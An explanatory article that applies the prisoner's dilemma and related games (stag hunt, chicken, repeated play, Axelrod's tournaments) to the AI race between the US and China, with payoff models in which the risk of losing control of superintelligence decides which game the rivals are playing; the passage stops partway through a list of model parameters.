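# The prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race

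## What the prisoner's dilemma is and how it came to describe the AI race

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised the game in 1950, and social scientists have since applied it to overfishing, pollution and arms races. In the debate about artificial intelligence, it is the usual explanation of why companies that fear the technology keep building it, and why the United States and China do not agree to stop.

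People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma claim that each company or country would like everyone to slow down, but none can risk slowing down alone, because a less careful rival would then reach the most powerful systems first. A philosophy teacher's 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, paraphrases this claim as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't" and rejects it.

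### The game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between developing AI carefully (cooperating) and racing (defecting). The table lists A's payoff first. The numbers only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

| | B goes carefully | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes carefully | 3, 3 (R, R) | 1, 4 (S, T) |
| A races | 4, 1 (T, S) | 2, 2 (P, P) |

The letters follow the convention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting alone, R the "reward" for mutual cooperation, P the "punishment" for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

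If B goes carefully, A gets 3 for going carefully too and 4 for racing, so A should race. If B races, A gets 1 for going carefully and 2 for racing, so A should still race. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best move whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so B races too. Each gets 2, though both would have gotten 3 if they had gone carefully.

To choose, each player needs to know only its own ranking of the four outcomes, not what the other will do. Reassurance therefore doesn't help, because even if A were certain that B would go carefully, A would still race to get 4 instead of 3.

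The psychologist Chester Insko distinguishes two motives for defecting in the encyclopedia entry *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)*. A player may defect out of greed, to gain more than mutual cooperation offers (T > R), or out of fear, to lose less if the other side defects (P > S). People who defend racing mostly cite fear, but a true prisoner's dilemma requires both motives.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest testing for an equilibrium by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their moves at once. Neither player would if both had announced that they will race, but both would if they had announced that they will go carefully. They also describe an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, one that each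 side keeps out of self-interest so long as the other keeps it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a pact to go carefully is not self-enforcing, so something outside the game would have to enforce it.

### The experiment at RAND

Soon after John Nash defined his equilibrium, two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, set out to show that it might predict behaviour badly. RAND was then studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. In January 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the same game 100 times, communicating only through their moves.

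The payoffs were in cents and differed between the two players. If both cooperated, Alchian earned half a cent and Williams earned one cent. If both defected, Alchian earned nothing and Williams earned half a cent. If only one defected, he earned one cent if he was Alchian or two if he was Williams, and the other player lost a cent. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each man's own payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S and the reason to defect doesn't depend on comparing one player's gains with the other's.

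If both had defected in every round, as the equilibrium predicts, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. They would have earned 50 cents and a dollar, respectively, if both had always cooperated. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that they actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents. Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, and both defected in only 14, so both cooperated in 60 rounds, Alchian defected alone in 18, and Williams defected alone in 8.

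Play was less friendly than those totals suggest. Williams tried cooperation first, and Alchian was slow to reciprocate, according to a comment by the economist Barkley Rosser at Econlib (2013). According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, both were mostly cooperating after ten or so rounds, but Alchian, unhappy with his smaller share, kept defecting now and then, and Williams punished each defection on the next move. Both men logged comments as they played, and after one defection Williams wrote, "The stinker." They cooperated without a break from round 83 to round 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when no retaliation could follow.

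Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not tend to play equilibrium strategies, and that a principle of splitting the difference explains their behaviour better. Nash disagreed, in comments that Flood later published. A hundred linked rounds, Nash wrote, amount to one large game with many moves, and a strategy is a complete plan for that game, including how to react to whatever the other player has done. Defecting every time is still the only exact equilibrium, because both players should defect in the last round, hence in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But Nash described another plan, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Two players following it are very nearly in equilibrium over 100 rounds, and exactly in equilibrium if nobody knows when the game will end. Nash was more surprised by how inefficiently the two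 men had cooperated. He thought that, for a proper test, the experimenters should have rotated the opponents and hidden the moves until the end.

Flood and Dresher published Nash's objection but kept their interpretation. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies could not settle the question, although Roth notes that later experimenters have found the same partial cooperation many times. Nash's point has held up better than either interpretation of the data. The proof that defection dominates applies to a single round, and players who will meet again are playing a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments later made famous.

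### Tucker's prisoners

Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash's thesis at Princeton, added the prisoners a few months later. He was preparing a talk for psychologists at Stanford when he saw the payoffs on a blackboard at RAND, and he made up a story to go with them. Rasmusen (2005) lists Tucker's handout, "A Two-Person Dilemma", as unpublished notes of May 1950.

In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. The prison terms vary between tellings. In the version by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, printed alongside Insko's entry, a man who confesses while his partner keeps silent gets one year and the partner gets ten. If both confess, they get five years each, and if neither does, they get three. Confessing shortens a man's sentence whatever his partner does, from ten years to five if the partner confesses and from three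 years to one if he keeps silent. So both confess and serve five years each, when they would have served three if both had kept silent.

Tucker's story gave the game its name and made it easy to remember, but it also changed the game by making the two players' payoffs equal and cutting the 100 rounds to one. The prisoners are isolated, decide once and cannot respond to each other's choice. Under these conditions the argument for defecting is conclusive, but Alchian and Williams had played under quite different ones at RAND. Most people who invoke the dilemma mean Tucker's version, and it matters for AI whether the players are more like his prisoners or like Alchian and Williams.

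### Four neighbouring games

Small changes in the ranking of the four outcomes produce different games with different predictions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to examine AI safety risks, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds cases of deadlock and harmony.

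| Game | Ordering | Where play settles | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Two powers prefer a mutual limit on autonomous weapons to an arms race, but each would most like to build them alone |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Two labs will each adopt a costly safety practice if sure that the other will |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects, the other gives way | Two governments each threaten to deploy an untested system, and disaster follows if neither backs down |
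| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Two governments think the danger slight and the prize large, and would rather both race than both pause |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both cooperate | Every extra builder adds so much danger that a lab gains by holding back even if its rival does not |

Insko's two motives, greed and fear, can be used to classify the games in the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, both push players towards defection. In the stag hunt, only fear does. In chicken, only greed does, because a player whose rival is certain to defect does better by cooperating. In harmony, neither does. Deadlock has both motives and differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that the players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so there is no shared loss for a treaty to prevent.

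As an alternative model, critics of the racing argument most often propose the stag hunt, which some writers call an assurance game or a trust dilemma. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can probably catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter who is sure of the partner should go for the stag, so reassurance does work in this game. But cooperation can still fail, because a hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and will take the hare.

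### From arms races to AI

Given where it began, the game soon became a standard model of arms races. The 2026 post gives a simple nuclear version. Building an arsenal lowers a country's payoff by 1, but a country that has one when its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If neither country builds, both get 0 (R = 0). If only one builds, it gains 1 (T = 1) and its rival loses 2 (S = −2). If both build, they reach a standoff and each loses 1 (P = −1). These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The argument about AI replaces the arsenal with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain.

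The idea also spread among people who worry about AI through the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Alexander took the name of Moloch, a Canaanite god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for what he called multipolar traps, situations in which competition forces everyone to give up something they all value and nobody can stop alone. The prisoner's dilemma is the first of his fourteen examples. Others are arms races, companies that cut wages to survive, and rats on a crowded island that abandon art for foraging. Later in the essay he presents advanced AI as a technology that could carry the process to its end. The name stuck, and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, has an entry on Moloch that credits Alexander and describes scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications without winning any more money in total.

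In these cases, as in the two-player game, individual and collective interests diverge. Each participant responds sensibly to the incentives, but all of them end up with an outcome they consider worse than one they could have reached together.

The mechanism is often different, though. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* points out that Alexander's own summary does not fit his first example, the prisoner's dilemma. He writes of the chance to sacrifice a value for an advantage, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." This describes selection, which acts on the rats and the companies but not on the prisoners. A prisoner who keeps silent gets a longer sentence, but he is not replaced by a more ruthless prisoner, and the game ends after one move.

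The post therefore proposes an evolutionary model, in which members of a large population always cooperate or always defect, meet in random pairs, and multiply according to their payoffs. If x is the share of cooperators, a defector's average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S). Both brackets are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so defectors always grow faster, and the share of cooperators shrinks towards zero from any starting mix that includes a defector.

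The difference matters for AI because, if two governments are choosing, their beliefs about the danger can change how they rank the outcomes, and therefore which game they are playing. Under selection, the beliefs of cautious developers matter much less, since a cautious lab that loses its investors and staff to a faster one drops out of the race even if its reasons are sound. Selection describes companies better than it describes the United States and China, because competition is not about to eliminate either country.

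With many players, a benefit often arrives only if enough of them cooperate, and defecting may then no longer be the best choice whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of 25 supporters of a candidate who needs 13 votes. A supporter's vote decides the result if exactly 12 others vote, and is otherwise wasted effort. The group can therefore settle at either zero votes or 13. Strictly speaking, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, though the temptation to stay home remains strong because in practice nobody can tell when the count stands at 12.

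Formal work on AI has mostly dealt with games between a few players. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how rivalry between teams erodes safety precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that arms control would not hold is the best-known recent version of the case for racing. RAND returned to the game in 2025 with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), in which two countries choose once, and at the same moment, between a baseline path and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon conclude that the countries can get stuck because neither can change course alone without losing out, though both would gain by changing together.

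Others accept the two-player frame but dispute the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as the central tenet of those who favour racing, then argues that racing adds so much risk and provokes rivals so much that it is against a country's own interest. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a state that believes both should expect a race to lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI, and that it therefore faces a trust dilemma.

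## How to tell from the payoffs which game an AI race is

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, simultaneously, either to pause work on superintelligence or to race for it. Two comparisons determine which game they are in. If China pauses, does the US do better by racing (T) or by pausing too (R)? If China races, does the US do better by racing too (P) or by pausing alone (S)? In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better in both cases. In a stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other. Most of the dispute is about the first comparison, which depends on how likely and how bad a loss of control would be.

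### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his conclusion that any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable". A country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. Aschenbrenner does not think that shared concern about safety would help, because a government that understands the danger of superintelligence will also understand the advantage it offers.

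In a 2026 social media post quoted in the same essay, Hunter Ash argues that the nuclear precedent is not reassuring. A country can build nuclear weapons and leave them unused, and a rival that attacks it can expect retaliation. With AGI, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival switches on a working system. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

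*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits the first formal model of this pressure to "Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, safety work slows a team down, so teams skimp on it to win, and knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger. The model assumes that a team's loss from a disaster is never greater than its gain from winning. Later models drop this assumption, and their conclusions change.

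### How the risk of losing control changes the game

Vaughn Papenhausen's *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side wins and the other loses. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first, and only the first system matters. With probability p, the side that builds it first loses control of it, which is equally bad for both sides.

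Let winning be worth 10, losing −10, loss of control −90 and no race 0.

| Payoff | Formula | 5% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (race alone) | 10(1 − p) − 90p | 5 | −10 |
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both race) | −90p | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (pause alone) | −10(1 − p) − 90p | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, T > R > P > S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, R > T > P > S, so it is a stag hunt. The game changes at the risk p where racing alone is worth as much as a mutual pause. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss when control fails, then (1 − p)W = pD at that point, which gives p = W/(W + D). Here W is 10 and D is 90, so the game changes at a 10% risk.

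The harm from losing the race does not appear in that formula, because a side whose rival has paused is in no danger of coming second. Making a loss worse therefore cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Ash's crossover of 50% is correct only if loss of control is as bad as winning is good. If loss of control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover falls to 1%.

Papenhausen also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma, but using them is a stag hunt if a first strike can weaken the enemy's retaliation without preventing it. Each side then prefers to hold fire if the other does, but to strike if the other is going to. With AI, the deterrent is the builder's own system rather than the enemy's missiles.

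Katja Grace, who writes for the research site AI Impacts, reached a similar result earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She supposes that a side loses 1 by building, that a lone builder who survives takes 10 from its rival, and that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything. Building alone is then worth −1, building together −6 and holding back alone −10, so each side should do whatever the other does.

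All of this depends on the ratio of D to W, which is a value judgement. A reader of Papenhausen's post objected that, for an individual decision-maker, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought that way might value winning as highly as avoiding doom, and Ash's 50% would then apply again. Papenhausen replied that government decision-makers do not seem to be considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

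### How much trust a pause needs

In a stag hunt, a side should pause only if it is sure enough that its rival will too. Papenhausen does not calculate how sure, but the threshold follows from the payoffs in the table. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P, so pausing is better when q is greater than (1 − p)W/(pD).

Just above the crossover, pausing is a side's better choice only if it is almost certain that its rival will pause too. At a 12% risk of losing control it must be about 81% sure, at 20% it must be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. So a government that puts the risk at 12% can believe that the race is a stag hunt, prefer a mutual pause to every other outcome, and still race because it is only 75% confident that the other side will pause.

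How bad it is to lose does matter here. If losing the race is as bad as losing control (−90 instead of −10), the crossover stays at 10%, but the confidence required rises from 44% to 80% at a 20% risk, and from 81% to 96% at a 12% risk. Even if Ash fears coming second this much, the game is still a stag hunt, but the cooperative outcome is much harder to reach.

This affects the trust-dilemma argument of Katzke and Futerman, who assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, as bad as extinction. But they also expect racing to endanger the leading side. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the leader finishes its project. And if the US did win, the few people in charge of the system would hold more power than democratic checks could contain. Each of these dangers lowers T, so a state needs less confidence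 that its rival will pause before it is willing to pause too.

Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be enough even if it is "far from perfect". They expect surveillance to reveal the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, and they see whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips as further safeguards.

However, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out a treaty on military AI in general, since AI's civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. They think a superintelligence project would be separate enough to inspect, but concede that this would change if developers could spread training across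 many sites or use far less computing power.

Timing is another difficulty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that verification slows a race during development but adds instability at the "breakout" stage, when one side is close enough to finish before anyone can respond. Aschenbrenner also worries about this stage. No treaty has yet tested either view, and the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of one in June 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes the contest between the two superpowers as barely controlled.

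### Assumptions that change the game

Papenhausen's "pause" means not building superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues model a pause as putting safety first, and a state that pauses may still build superintelligence before its rival. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and loss of control lowers both sides' payoffs by C. The greater the uncertainty about the technology, σ, the less a lead or extra speed affects who wins.

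Take two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82%. With s = 0.85 as the probability that a racing winner keeps control, and B = (1 − s)/σ = 1.5 as the advantage from speed, the formulas give two thresholds:

- A mutual pause is stable when C ≥ (1 − e^(−B))/(2(1 − s)) − 1, which is about 1.6.
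- Pausing is best even against a rival that races when C ≥ s(e^B − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1, which is about 8.9.

Below 1.6 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, between 1.6 and 8.9 it is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 it is harmony. In Papenhausen's model, at the same 15% risk, a mutual pause becomes stable only when loss of control is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The thresholds differ because the two models define a pause differently. A state gives up much less by pausing if it still has an even chance of winning safely.

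Both thresholds fall if the winner takes less than everything. If a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also favours restraint, because cutting corners then adds less to the chance of winning. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Rivals who are unequal can face a situation that none of the symmetrical games describes. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and let C be 2. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger to it. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning safely, which is better than racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A treaty that reassured the laggard about the leader's intentions would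 not help, because the laggard races even when it is certain the leader will pause.

An AI race is a game of chicken only if a second racer adds enough danger that giving way is better than racing a rival who won't stop. In Papenhausen's model a second racer adds no danger, because only the first system matters. A state whose rival is already racing can join in without making catastrophe more likely, and it gains an even chance of winning, so giving way is never better. But suppose that one racer alone runs a 5% risk of catastrophe, while two racers run a 20% risk because each rushes the other or because the loser's system can also escape. With the earlier values, racing alone is worth 5, a mutual pause 0, pausing alone −14 and racing together −18. The game is then chicken, because pausing is better than racing if the other side races, and each side will try to convince the other that it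 cannot be stopped.

Even when a second racer adds danger, the game may not be chicken. If the lone racer's risk were 12% and the joint risk 25%, racing alone would no longer beat a mutual pause, and the game would be harmony. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a race between equal rivals is never chicken. In the example above, a second racer raises the overall risk only from about 12% to 15%. If loss of control is bad enough that a state would pause while its rival races, just to avoid adding those three points, the state also prefers a mutual pause to racing alone.

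Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject chicken as the model and propose a stag hunt instead. In their stag hunt, the reward for cooperating is avoiding dangerous misunderstandings and gaining from commercial AI. The US and China could be in a stag hunt over those things and still be in a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence, so the argument does little to settle whether either country would pause superintelligence development.

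Grace questions another assumption, that a state's caution does nothing for its rival's safety. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. Full investment in safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. The player should still go as slowly as possible, because making the rival safer is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning. Grace does not trust the details of the model, but she uses it to show that racing may be unwise on purely selfish grounds even when the risk looks low and the rival looks reckless.

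States could also interfere with each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), published by RAND in June, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the US and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, a shift in the same direction as in Papenhausen's model.

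Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see sabotage as a source of stability. If rivals would reliably disable any bid for dominance, racing alone would gain nothing, so T would fall. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A RAND researcher replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible". If nobody believes the threat, it doesn't lower T.

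### When the rival is going to race anyway

Tan draws the opposite conclusion from the same shared danger. In Tan's model, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy first or follow. If π is the probability that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment and D the harm from a catastrophe, then a leader who takes the whole prize gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower gets −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect". The state therefore deploys first whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

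Suppose deployment costs 1, catastrophe costs 90 and the risk is 20%. Leading is better than following once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 23.75. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Doubling the cost of catastrophe leaves the first figure unchanged and raises the second to 46.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

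This does not contradict Papenhausen. The cost of losing control also cancels out of the difference between P and S in the earlier table, which is 10(1 − p). It still affects the comparison between T and R, but Tan's states never make that comparison, because choosing between leading and following assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan makes the same point about the 2025 RAND model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose players choose before the race has begun. The cancellation effect therefore shows how hard it is for one state to leave a race once the other is committed to it, but not that two states would refuse to stop together while they still could.

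Tan's second result is less favorable to a pause. If each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, then the worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason each has to win the race. The same belief raises the trust needed for a pause in Papenhausen's game. A government that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30% should pause only if it is about 55% sure that the rival will too, up from 44% without this belief.

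### What leaders believe about the risk

Governments act on the risk they perceive, so a race can start even if only one of them thinks the risk is low. Suppose Washington puts the risk of losing control at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%. With the payoffs in the table, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer a mutual pause, but it knows Beijing will race, so it races too, because racing together (−18) is better for it than pausing alone (−26).

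The fact that competitors are racing doesn't prove that racing is in anyone's interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city has no reason to want the biggest one just because other cities are pulling theirs in.

According to Papenhausen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably not negligible. Papenhausen concludes that, by these leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. On the numbers used here, however, 10% is exactly the crossover, where a side would need to be certain that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself. None of the four leaders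 can commit a government to cooperating, either.

China's president, Xi Jinping, mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in a 2026 speech, though Papenhausen is unsure how much to read into it. President Trump has spoken mainly of winning. Babic and Wong report that he declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee. That decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months will be decisive, so Washington may rate both the prize for winning and the danger lower than Aschenbrenner does.

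Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. American voters seem worried. In a February 2026 Pew poll, which Papenhausen cites, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But in Papenhausen's model, a leader who privately puts the chance of losing control at 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 20% is in a stag hunt, and either could publicly warn of the danger.

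## How repetition and visibility change the prediction

The games so far allow each side a single choice. In practice, governments and AI companies repeatedly decide how fast to go, and each can respond to what the others did last time. When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is no longer always the best plan.

### Why the future can deter defection

Suppose the payoffs are the ones most researchers use, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and both players follow Nash's plan of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It can be less than 1 because players care less about later gains or because the game may end before the next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is much the same either way.

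A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For cooperating to be worth at least as much as defecting, the next round must count at least half as much as this one, so δ must be at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4. Axelrod (2000) calls this influence of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

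If the players know which round is last, future rounds no longer give them a reason to cooperate. Neither gains by cooperating in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Nash made this point about the 100-round game played at RAND. The same argument applies if the players agree only on a maximum number of rounds, even if they expect to stop sooner.

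The argument depends on each player being certain that the other is rational, and that the other has the same certainty about them. According to the encyclopedia, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore cooperation until near the end of the game. If one player might return cooperation for cooperation, the other has a reason to keep cooperating.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however long the game. A long repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore resembles a stag hunt, in which the players must coordinate to reach the better of two stable outcomes.

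### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which strategies do well when players cannot be sure how the others will play. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a computer tournament whose entrants were mainly game theory experts. Each of the 14 programs played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most total points won, regardless of how many opponents it had outscored.

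The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, where constant mutual cooperation would have earned 600 and constant mutual defection 200.

Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants knew the results of the first tournament but, unlike in that one, did not know how long a match would last. The rules gave each move a 0.346% chance of being the last, and Axelrod drew a set of match lengths in advance, ranging from 63 to 308 moves.

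Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four qualities. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and it is clear enough for opponents to understand. In the first tournament, the eight nice programs took the top eight places.

Later analyses support niceness better than they support tit for tat itself. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, in every possible way, and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit for tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%.

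In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving 1980 programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate version of tit for tat that can break a cycle of retaliation, won 31%. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, Borufsen's placed 16th, the highest of the original entries. Most of the strategies above it came from automated training, and the new winners seemed to gain by exploiting weak opponents.

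A strategy's rank thus depends on who else is playing. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it wins tournaments by doing fairly well against almost everyone. A country with a single rival has no other matches in which to make up for its losses, so it can learn little from the rankings and more from the conditions under which retaliation deters defection.

### What happens when players make mistakes

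Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the other retaliates, while the first cooperates, copying the other's previous move. They then take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. In a long game, any steady rate of error, however small, lowers their average from 3 points a round to 2.25, the same as two players who choose at random.

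In the early 1990s the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied two strategies that cope better. Generous tit for tat sometimes answers a defection with cooperation. How often it can safely do so depends on the payoffs, and the encyclopedia gives a formula by Per Molander for the highest safe rate:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this is one defection in three. More generosity would invite exploitation.

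Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after getting T or R and changes it after getting P or S. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round, and then both return to cooperation. The strategy is weak against an opponent who always defects, because it cooperates every other round.

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that repetition can also allow extortion. Their "zero-determinant" strategies let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate version can ensure, for example, that the player's gain above the mutual-defection payoff is three times the opponent's. With the usual payoffs, an opponent who always cooperates then gets about 1.9 a round and the extorter about 3.7. The opponent still does better than by always defecting, which would bring 1 a round. But two extorters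 end up defecting against each other.

Extortionate strategies have not done especially well in tournaments. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant and related strategies to Axelrod's tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit for tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were spread down the ranking. In a separate test with only the original entries, tit for tat fell out of the top ten when each move had a 1% chance of error.

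In an AI race, a false report that a rival had secretly restarted a training run could have the same effect as an accidental defection. Forgiving one apparent defection in three would help prevent a feud, but it would be dangerous if a single real defection could decide the race.

### A race that may end in any round

Nobody can retaliate against a rival that has already won for good. Abraham and colleagues extend their 2025 model to allow for this. In each round, two countries choose between slow and fast development, and the game ends when one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the economic and military work that now needs human thought. The model uses these quantities:

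- A is the value of developing AGI first, and B the value of coming second.
- x is the chance that a slow country comes first when its rival is fast. Countries going at the same speed have equal chances.
- c is the cost to both countries if either was going fast when AGI arrived.
- h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round.

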